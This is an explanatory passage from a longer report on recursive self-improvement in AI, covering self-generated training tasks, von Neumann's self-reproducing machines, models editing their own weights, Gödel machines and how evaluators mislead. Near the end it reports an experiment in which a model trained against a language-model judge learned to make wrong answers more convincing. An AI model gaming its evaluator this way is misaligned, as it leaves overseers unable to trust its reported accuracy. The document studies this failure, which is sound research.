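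The smaller model's score fell to 46.52 in a fourth round. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the majority answers also declined from 79% in the first round as the questions got harder.

Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same four starting models, and R-Zero scored higher in mathematics on all of them, by 1 to 3.5 points. This doesn't show that voting is a better check than running code, since R-Zero had trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programs. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents a follow-up method that brings back some human data. It gives the Challenger a few human-written tasks as examples and mixes human-written tasks into the Solver's training.

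### Writing the whole environment

Absolute Zero and R-Zero generate questions that take a single answer. Many tasks people want AI agents to do take many steps, and each step changes the situation. SPADE, released in August 2026, has a language model write environments for practicing such tasks. Each environment is a Python program that sets up a starting situation, computes the effect of each action, assigns rewards and determines when the task is over. A simple example would be a word-guessing game with six turns.

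One model again plays both roles, as designer and as learner. The designer also writes a hint for each environment, which may describe the key idea but must not give the answer. The learner plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the designer's regret is

$$r_D(e) = \bar{r}_A(e \mid h) - \bar{r}_A(e)$$

where *e* is the environment, *h* is the hint and each *r̄_A* is the learner's average return. This is PAIRED's formula with the second agent replaced by the learner itself, after it has read the hint. In one of SPADE's environments, a task about audio, the learner averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. An environment that remains hopeless with the hint scores close to zero, and so does one that the learner can already solve.

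In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the learner wins between 40% and 60% of the time, a range the researchers picked. The smaller models improved even though their hints misled them so often that measured regret was below zero for long stretches, and the system counts negative regret as zero. The second component may therefore explain much of their improvement.

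The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, none of which SPADE had used for training. They compared SPADE with training on RLVE, a set of 400 human-written environments with adjustable difficulty.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After RLVE | After SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
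| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead is small in the first two rows, where RLVE did better on both competition-mathematics tests. SPADE's advantage is clearer with the 30-billion-parameter model, where it leads on seven of the eight benchmarks. All the runs had the same number of training steps, but SPADE also used computing power to write environments and to play them with hints, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. In a separate experiment, the designer wrote environments with simulated software tools, and the largest model's score on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

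Liu, Yu and colleagues removed parts of SPADE to find out where its gains came from. Its designer normally reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents before it writes an environment. Without these documents, the largest model reached only 53.5, and the designer at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of variety, a hundred environments contained about 68 distinct ones with the documents and four without them. So most of the variety came from outside the model, largely from text that people had written.

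The choice of skills mattered nearly as much. The researchers told the designer to cover six, such as spatial reasoning and causal inference. With only two, the final score was 53.7, and more than half of the gain was lost.

A stronger model could not easily replace the moving curriculum either. When GPT-5.5 wrote a fixed set of environments in advance, the learner reached 53.0. When the model itself designed the environments, but without training or memory of earlier ones, the learner ended at 40.5, almost ten points below its score before training. Because that run removed both the designer's training and its memory, it doesn't isolate the value of training the designer. Even the full system produced many environments that were too easy or too hard to be useful. By the end of training, the learner's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of them.

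### What people still decide

Each system chooses its tasks within limits that people set:

| Condition | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Three types of task about short programs | Mathematics questions | Games for six skills, or simulated software tools |
| Code that checks answers | Python, with validity checks that people wrote | A vote among the Solver's answers, under a rule that people wrote | The model writes the scoring code, which must pass checks that people wrote |
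| Base model | Supplied by people | Supplied by people | Supplied by people |
| Computing budget | Set by people | Set by people; 8,000 candidate questions per round | Set by people; 400 rounds of 24 environments |

People also wrote the training algorithm in all three cases, and none of the systems can change it.

The second row varies most between systems. In Absolute Zero, no program the model writes can change how Python evaluates it. In SPADE, the model decides what counts as success in each environment, so a bug in its scoring code could teach the learner something false. Other systems from 2026 add more checks. In EvoEnv, described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a model also writes Python environments that generate problems and score the answers, but each environment must pass checks of its validity, consistency, difficulty and novelty before it enters the training pool.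 In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), people review the environments that have passed the automatic checks. The faults they find become new checks, and the process repeats until they find no more. This still takes human labour, but only once per class of fault rather than once per task.

Researchers call this joint change in the learner and its environment *co-evolution*. The survey by Liu and colleagues places it one stage before recursive self-improvement and classes Absolute Zero and R-Zero lower still, as methods of training a model. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a similar cycle for robots. An agent would practise in a simulation that becomes more complex and realistic, then move into the physical world, where its experience would help correct the simulation. They count such a cycle as recursive only if it also changes the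 improvement process, including the task generators and the code that verifies results, and if the changed process outperforms the old one.

SPADE meets part of this standard, because its task generator does change. The designer's instructions stayed the same throughout training, but the share of its physics environments that printed the formula needed to solve them fell from 25% early on to 5% late. This is evidence that the designer learned to set harder tasks. None of the experiments compares an early designer with a late one on the same learner, so it is still unclear whether the designer also became a better teacher. The designer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express.

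### Changing the environment without a growing genome

All of these systems learn from rewards that people defined. Natural selection works without such a reward, and organisms change their surroundings through niche construction as they evolve. If natural selection with niche construction could by itself drive a population towards greater complexity, nobody would need to design a curriculum or even a reward.

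*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, July 2026) tested this in a simulated world, a grid of 128 by 128 cells on which two chemicals spread and react. The grid holds 512 agents, each with a genome, a string of instructions that determines whether it moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing. Agents are not scored on their behaviour. An offspring is rejected only if its genome requires too many resources to maintain, and longer genomes require more. In an earlier experiment, evolution had continued under these rules in seven of twelve runs, but the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off. Sharma predicted that agents would get past this ceiling if they could alter a shared chemical field.

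In half of the runs, secretion worked normally. In the other half, the sham control, agents ran the same secretion code and used the same amount of energy, but the program never added the chemical to the field. Any difference between the two conditions would therefore have to come from the field itself, not from the energy used to secrete.

Over 20 runs of 50,000 generations each, the agents in the working runs changed their environment, raising the average concentration of the chemical to 0.478, compared with zero in the sham runs. But complexity did not grow in either condition, and a second measure, based on the agents' sequences of actions, was 0.068 in both. The ability to alter one's surroundings is therefore not sufficient for complexity to grow, at least in this system.

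The result can't show much more than that, because the genome used a fixed alphabet. Evolution could make the genome longer or shorter but couldn't add new kinds of instruction, and the agents had only three possible actions. They may already have been about as complex as their genomes allowed, in which case no environment could have made them more complex. The set-up may also be flawed. Sharma lists an agent's inputs as the two background chemicals and its own energy level, but not the secreted chemical. If the agents couldn't sense the secreted chemical, it could hardly have affected their behaviour, and a null result was to be expected.

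Earlier work shows that niche construction can still affect evolution in other ways when the genome is small and fixed. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) gave simulated organisms four genes, one of which set how much they altered their habitat. The state of the habitat directly affected which organisms survived and how many it could support. Populations went through mass extinctions, arms races and oscillations, and when organisms competed within each habitat, niche construction made both the population and the habitats more diverse. Because the number of genes was fixed, this model could not have shown growing complexity either.

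Sharma's next version replaced the string with a small network that mutations can enlarge, and protected new types of network from immediate competition. In four preliminary runs of 5,000 generations, genome complexity began to differ between the working and sham conditions. In a later version, where the environments also diversified, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma capped them at 52 nodes, the variety of the agents' actions stopped increasing after about 1,200 generations and stayed at less than a third of what the uncapped agents reached. This fits the idea that a richer environment helps only if the agents' own structure can grow with it, though the comparison used only one random seed. The networks' useful structure also grew less than their size suggests, since the large network performed just as well after Sharma removed 80% of its connections.

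## Access to its own workings and the power to change them

An AI system that can't alter its own structure may soon stop making progress, like Sharma's agents with capped networks. Access to its own workings is therefore the second of the six conditions. A system may be able to inspect some parts of itself and change others, but which parts depends on what counts as "itself".

### Where the self ends

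In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" is and argues that the boundary drawn around a system affects what we can expect of it. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because without new input the signal degrades into noise. He also says that a model can't yet produce equally good signals for improving every layer of its own architecture.

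The narrowest boundary around the system includes only the model's *weights*, the parameters that training sets. No system defined this way could improve itself, because weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until code runs it. The widest boundary includes the whole laboratory and its staff, which would mean that every AI company has been improving itself for years.

The most useful boundary of the self lies between these two and includes the model and its harness, along with any extra copies of the model that the harness runs. The staff, the tests they write and the computers they pay for are outside it and count as conditions that others set. If a model trains a successor, the successor and its harness become the self in the next round.

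This choice answers part of Salvaggio's objection, because a system can improve itself while taking in information from outside, as organisms do. Absolute Zero took in outside information whenever Python checked an answer, whereas R-Zero relied on majority votes and so was closer to the closed loop he describes. The boundary also makes some claims more modest, because the system supplied only the change if people wrote the test that selected it.

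### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Two opposite answers seemed obvious to him. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a full description of each part as well as the means to produce it. This suggests that a machine can build only simpler machines, but today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

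His solution, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), was that machines below a threshold number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He used "complexity" to mean roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure it.

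To show that building need not lead to ever simpler machines, he designed one that floats among spare parts and reproduces itself. It has a constructor, *A*, which builds any machine from a coded description, a copier, *B*, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, *C*. It also carries a tape that describes *A*, *B* and *C*. Reproduction takes three steps:

1. *C* has *B* copy the tape.
2. *C* has *A* follow one copy and build a new *A*, *B* and *C* from the spare parts.
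3. *C* attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine works from a description because its own body would be hard to copy directly. Its parts connect in every direction, so it would be hard for a copier to track which ones it had already recorded. A description on tape is much easier to copy because the copier can read it from one end to the other.

The design also avoids an infinite regress. A tape that described the whole machine, including the tape, would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only *A*, *B* and *C*. *A* follows the instructions on the tape, and *B* copies the tape without interpreting it, so the offspring gets one too.

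If the tape describes a further device, *D*, along with *A*, *B* and *C*, a parent without *D* builds an offspring that has it. The offspring is more complex than its parent and passes *D* on. But the design doesn't explain where a useful *D* would come from. Von Neumann's example of a change to the tape is a random error. An error in the description of *D* gives the offspring a different device, which its own offspring inherit, while an error in the description of *A*, *B* or *C* leaves the offspring sterile.

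### A program that contains its own description

Software can do the same thing in one line. A program that prints its own source code is known as a *quine*, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use one to connect von Neumann's machine with AI. A version in Python is:

```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name `c`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap where Python inserts quoted text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second half fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the line above. The template serves as the tape, since the program uses it both as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills it.

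The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result behind this trick, his *second recursion theorem*. Take any computable rule *f* that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program *e* for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where *φ* with a program's name beneath it stands for what that program computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same results for the same inputs. In plain words, whatever the rule does, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. It follows that a programmer can write any program as though it had its own source code to hand. If *f* turns a program into one that prints that program's code, *e* is a quine. If *f* turns a program into one that simulates it for a limited number of steps, *e* simulates itself.

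### Whether self-improvement needs introspection

Zhang and colleagues use the word *introspection* for this ability of a program to simulate itself, which has nothing to do with consciousness. They build a self-improving program, *ω*, by adding two more stages:

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

The program simulates its own code for at most *T* steps, a stage written *f_T*. Then *V* evaluates the result and *M* writes a revised program, which can repeat the process. A program of this kind can provably reach any other program through some series of revisions, including revisions that replace *V* and *M*. However, no general procedure can recognise in every case which programs are better.

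They also argue that complete self-modification *requires* this structure. By complete, they mean that the system can write anything at any place in its code while leaving the rest unchanged. They assume that nobody hands the system its own code and that the system itself computes every change. The argument then runs:

1. A system that can make any edit can make an empty one, which changes nothing.
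2. To produce the unchanged result, it has to write out its whole code, so it must be able to generate all of it.
3. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts.
4. The system must therefore hold a compact description of its working parts, along with machinery that expands it, as a quine does.

From this, Zhang and colleagues conjecture an *introspection threshold*. Below it, self-improvement stalls or goes backwards as errors build up. At or above it, a system could keep improving without people, although they don't claim that every revision would make it better.

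They think today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models have some idea of which questions they can answer, but they detect their own errors unreliably. They review mixed evidence on self-prediction. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so it can't read itself from end to end.

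The step from theorem to requirement is weak. Step 2 holds only if a system has to write out its successor in full. A program can edit one file on a disk and leave the others unchanged without reading them. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the disk is then supplying the system's code, which they have ruled out. But if the disk holds the model and its harness, the stored files are part of the system and already describe it completely. Most software meets the requirement in this sense, and doing so takes no understanding. A harness can copy a model and run the copy without any information about what the weights do.

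Self-improvement also doesn't require complete self-modification. A system has to find some useful changes, but it doesn't have to be able to make every possible change. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a similar criticism of von Neumann's design, that a universal constructor is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

People regularly improve machines that they can't fully describe. Researchers train neural networks without knowing what most of the weights do, since the training algorithm needs only a measure of error and a way to reduce it. Trial and error needs even less, because a system can change something, test the result and keep the change if it helps. Zhang and colleagues' own framework allows *M* and *V* to be a genetic algorithm, which works in roughly this way.

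They do exclude blind mutation, which they equate with the degenerative side of von Neumann's threshold. This is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's own machine, which can change by random mutation even though it is past the threshold. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, interprets his threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. Von Neumann thought it inconceivable that early organisms contained any description of their complex descendants.

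A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A system that can predict what a change will do should need fewer trials than one that can't, which matters a great deal when the system has billions of weights and most random changes do harm. Its model of itself could still be partial. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that had to model itself but could observe only part of its own operation. The researchers assumed that its knowledge and resources would always fall short, and they barred it from rewriting the part that managed its motivations. Their prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogue.

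### What a system can see, alter and keep

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four layers that a system based on a language model might change: its prompt, its memory and skills, its weights, and its harness code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, compares how long changes last. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends, weight updates made during use typically last for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. The table shows the layers alongside how long changes to them last, and separates two ways of changing weights.

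| What changes | What the system can see | What it can alter | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All of the text | Its instructions for the current task | Nothing after the task, unless the harness saves it |
| Memory and skills | Stored notes and routines | What it can look up in later tasks | The store, for as long as someone keeps it |
| Harness code | All of the code, if people give it access | Its tools, the order of its steps and when it stops | The new code, which may also work with a later model |
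| Weights, through training | Its own outputs and their scores | Potentially every weight, but only through the data or rewards it produces | The new weights, in every later use of that model |
| Weights, by direct editing | The numbers, but not what most of them do | Any weights that people leave open to it | The new weights, in every later use of that model |

Harness code is ordinary text that a model can understand and revise, and some agents already rewrite theirs. But an agent that rewrites only its harness still depends on the same model for most of its ability. The model's weights hold most of what it has learned, and they are much harder to interpret. A change to the weights also affects every task the model does, so a bad edit can ruin abilities unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix.

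### A model that edits its own weights

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues knew of no established evidence that a deployed language model had access to its own weights and control over them. Four months later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that gave both to four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

Each model received its graded answers to practice math problems and a summary of how it had failed. It could then write Python code to read and replace the weights of a second copy of itself, while the copy doing the reasoning stayed fixed. The software blocked training, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning about it. The model could run code up to 200 times. It could also run the second copy up to 20 times, either to read its *hidden states*, the numbers one layer passes to the next, or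 to carry out a *paired test*, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Using the same seeds removes some of the luck from the comparison.

The 27-billion-parameter model's main fault was that it often failed to finish. In one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited the late layers, where the two differed most, and its tests showed that these edits did harm. It then moved to layer 8 and calculated the direction, *u*, from the average state of 20 finished answers to that of 20 unfinished ones. It weakened that direction by 5% in the two matrices, *W*, that produce the layer's output:

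$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The gain is small and only just statistically significant.

Larger gains came after the researchers changed the procedure. The model could now test several edits side by side, and before it submitted one, the software checked the edit on 256 reserved practice problems. Of the first eight sessions, five ended with the model withdrawing. The other three produced these edits:

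| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Gain on unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the part of layer 63's output that lay along one measured direction | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Although this was the best of eight sessions, luck is very unlikely to explain the gain, because 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 only without it. Most of the gain probably came from finishing answers that the model could already work out, rather than from learning new mathematics, since the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The fix is still a lasting improvement, because the edited model needs no special prompt or extra computing power per answer.

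The smaller models did much worse. Only 10% of the 2-billion-parameter model's code runs worked, and it made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, and in its own tests accuracy fell from 44.1% to zero. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

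Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. However, they analysed only one session of each smaller model working on its own weights, and all of these sessions used the 16,384-token limit, which makes tests slow. The largest model didn't improve itself under that limit either, though it detected that its edit wasn't working and withdrew it.

A second task gives clearer evidence of a difference. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with very strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The three smaller models repaired nothing. The largest model compared the biggest weight in each matrix with the median, found one that was 1,397 times as large, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before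 the damage. If the model had changed only the damaged matrix, accuracy would have reached 55.0%, so its edits to healthy matrices undid much of the repair. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, since noise less than a third as strong had hardly affected the model.

The model didn't need to understand itself completely to do this. The researchers gave it the full file of its weights, but it worked from averages, outliers and test results. This shows that a model can improve itself without the kind of self-contained description that Zhang and colleagues require. It doesn't refute their theorem, which doesn't cover systems that are given their own code. People still set most of the conditions, including the task, the tools, the tests and which weights were off limits.

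The experiment demonstrates self-improvement, but not recursive self-improvement. Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as improving over eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so no edited model ever edited itself, and later edits did not build on earlier ones. The check also failed to identify the best edit. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although one was nearly worthless and the other was the best. A system that kept the highest-scoring edit would have chosen the one from session 2 and missed the larger gain.

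## Telling whether a change is an improvement

A misleading check like the one in Fan and colleagues' experiment does more harm when a system improves itself repeatedly, because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. Checks range from mathematical proofs to a model's rating of its own work.

### Requiring a proof

The Gödel machine has the strictest standard for accepting a change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

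The machine starts with an ordinary method for choosing its actions, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its designers also supply a *utility function*, which measures success. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

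Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its code, and *Env* is the state of its environment. The reward at step *τ* is *r(τ)*, the current step is *t*, and the last step is *T*. *E* with the subscript *μ* means the average over the ways the environment might behave.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. Some describe the computer, the machine's starting code and the cost of each computation. Others describe the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms can even cover the proof searcher itself, by the same trick that a quine uses. The machine then works like this:

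1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a *target theorem* about it, which states that switching to the rewrite at a particular moment, *t*₁, would bring more utility than not switching.
2. If it finds no proof, the machine carries on as before while the searcher tries other proofs and other rewrites.
3. If it finds one before *t*₁, the machine hands control to the rewrite at that moment.
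4. The rewrite can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the target theorem compares the rewrite with everything the machine might gain by waiting. Suppose a rewrite would earn 100 units of reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, but waiting would lead to another worth 120, even after the delay. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

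Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes *globally optimal*, but this means only that, under the machine's utility function and axioms, switching now is better than waiting for its searcher to find something else. A better program might exist that the searcher would never find. And if the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change is useful.

The guarantee extends to recursive improvement. Because utility covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, a proof in favour of a new proof searcher has to account for the further rewrites that searcher would lead to.

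### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some proofs should be short. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making the change or leaving the code alone. Most interesting changes are harder to prove worthwhile. To prove that new weights would improve a language model, the machine would have to work out how billions of numbers affect the model's behaviour on tasks that nobody has described exactly.

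The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every program that might write a proof, and gives each a share of the time equal to its assumed probability. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, all equally likely, and the program that would find the proof is 20 instructions long. Its share is one part in 10²⁰, so the search can take around 10²⁰ times as many steps as that program would take alone. This is efficient in theory, because the factor doesn't grow as the problem gets harder, but no real machine could run that many steps. The machine could replace its slow searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one had found the first proof.

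Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This isn't very convincing, since people often adopt a change because it worked in trials. The machine can use trials too, by treating its observations as new axioms and reasoning about probabilities. But it still needs assumptions strong enough to infer from a change's success in trials that the change will raise expected utility.

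Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, observe that working systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. These systems include several with "Gödel" in their names.

### No perfect judge

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can always finish, accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a very simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and gets 0 otherwise.

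Suppose a perfect gate existed, one that accepts a replacement program exactly when it scores higher than the current program. Let a program's score be its output, and let the current program score 0. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that someone can write a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate would then either accept a replacement that is no improvement or reject one that is, so a perfect gate cannot exist.

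Randomness doesn't solve the problem. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that flips coins can't even keep its chance of error below a third in every case. Keeping the gate secret doesn't solve it either, because the program it misjudges still exists, even if it is harder to write.

A gate that decides which changes to keep should block bad changes and let good ones through. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, because the gate can reject everything or accept everything. A gate that requires proof that a change is an improvement, like the Gödel machine's, accepts no false improvements if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones.

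None of this rules out self-improvement. The theorem is about a guarantee that covers every possible program, and few real proposals contain a copy of the test used to judge them. A test that was usually right about the changes a system actually proposed could be good enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to a test that involves consulting a person, but that doesn't show that people judge such changes well.

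The impossibility disappears altogether if the gate has a time limit and a finite list of proposals, because it can simply run each one. The troublesome program can't finish in time, since it would have to run the whole gate first. But the gate now measures only what a program can do within the limit, and Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Consider a system that solves all of its ten tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update speeds up one task and breaks another:

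| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that works perfectly by its own measure accepts all five updates, and the system loses half its ability. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

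### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Practical systems use many kinds of evaluator. In their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank them by how reliable they are:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Works only where people can state the goal formally |
| Execution | Running code against a set of tests | Faulty code can still pass |
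| Learned judge | A model that grades another model's essay | Has errors of its own, which training can exploit |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | The model may be consistently wrong |

The survey finds that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from systems with evaluators near the top. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster ways for Google's computers to multiply matrices. Both write programs that an automatic evaluator can score. At the other end, the survey describes an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again.

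Chen and colleagues call the link between evaluators and gains a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern may partly reflect the tasks, since formal verifiers and code tests mostly exist for mathematics and programming. Models might improve faster in these subjects for other reasons, for example because they can make thousands of quick practice attempts.

An experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the evaluator and keeping the task the same. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics problems, using rewards from a language-model judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the researchers used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct one, accuracy rose by about three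 percentage points.

The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers, and after one round it accepted 89%, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. Chen and colleagues call this a *self-confirming loop*. It is particularly likely when the judge and the model share weights, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

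A second judge helps only if its mistakes are different. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a formula for how much a second judge will overstate a gain:

$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\left(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}\right)$$

All the quantities are averages. The first judge's bias in favour of a system is *b*, and *λ* is the fraction of that bias that the second judge shares. If the first judge overrates the starting system by 2 points and the final one by 12, a second judge that shares half the bias will overstate the gain by 5 points. Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee a low *λ*. In the mathematics experiment, judges from other model families also accepted the convincing wrong answers.

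Evaluators that avoid this problem exist for only some tasks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of the self-improving systems it surveys rely on an answer key or a test. Their gains are real, but they demonstrate ability only on problems that have one.

### How luck passes for improvement

Even with a fair test, a system can still keep the wrong changes if the scores are noisy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a system that tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and keeps a change whenever the new version scores higher than the current one.

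The first change has an even chance of beating the original. The second is kept only if its score is the highest of three, which has a probability of one in three, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The log would show about four improvements, each with a better score than the last. Their apparent size depends on the noise. On a test of 100 problems, a system whose true success rate is 50% will typically score about 5 points too high or too low. The highest of 100 such scores will, on average, be too high by 2.5 times that amount, so the system would appear to have gained about 12.5 points, even though its expected gain on fresh problems is zero.

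This calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent. In practice, two versions given the same test often succeed and fail on the same problems, which reduces the number of false improvements.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways a reused test can mislead. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Testing over many rounds creates more chances for a lucky score to pass as an improvement. A system that uses its scores to design its next change also gradually fits itself to the particular problems in the test. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two problems but not the third.

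Their method, REUSE, never shows the system its scores. The system learns only whether a candidate replaced the current version. To decide this, REUSE looks at the problems that one version solved and the other didn't. If the new version is no better, it should win at most about half of these, like a coin landing heads. REUSE accepts it only if so many wins would be very unlikely by chance. The chance that it allows for each comparison is

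$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{K} \cdot \frac{w\,v}{H}$$

Here *α* is the acceptable probability of at least one false acceptance in the entire run, and *K* is the number of candidates per round. The weights *w* and *v* divide *α* among the rounds and the possible numbers of accepted changes. *H* is the number of decision sequences that could have led to this round with the same number of accepted changes. For example, with eight candidates per round, there are 36 × 8² = 2,304 ways to accept two changes in the first nine rounds. The system receives no information about the test except these decisions, so a guarantee that covers every possible sequence also covers the one that occurred.

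Suppose *α* is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and two versions differ on 50 problems. If the new version wins 35 of them, the chance of doing so well by luck is 0.33%, and an ordinary test would accept it. With half of each allowance reserved for estimating the size of the gain, REUSE would require 37 wins in the first round and 46 in the tenth, after two accepted changes.

In one experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds to a program that classified land by its forest cover. The acceptance rule REUSE accepted no false improvements, while under other rules they made up as much as 20.7% of accepted changes. But the program's final performance under REUSE was about the same as under the best alternatives, so the false improvements had made the record of progress misleading without doing much harm to the result.

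Like a proof requirement, the stricter standard rejects some real improvements. The smaller an improvement is, the larger the test must be to detect it. Sun and colleagues used tests of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, whereas Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work for agents, has 89 tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the test is a random sample of the work that matters.

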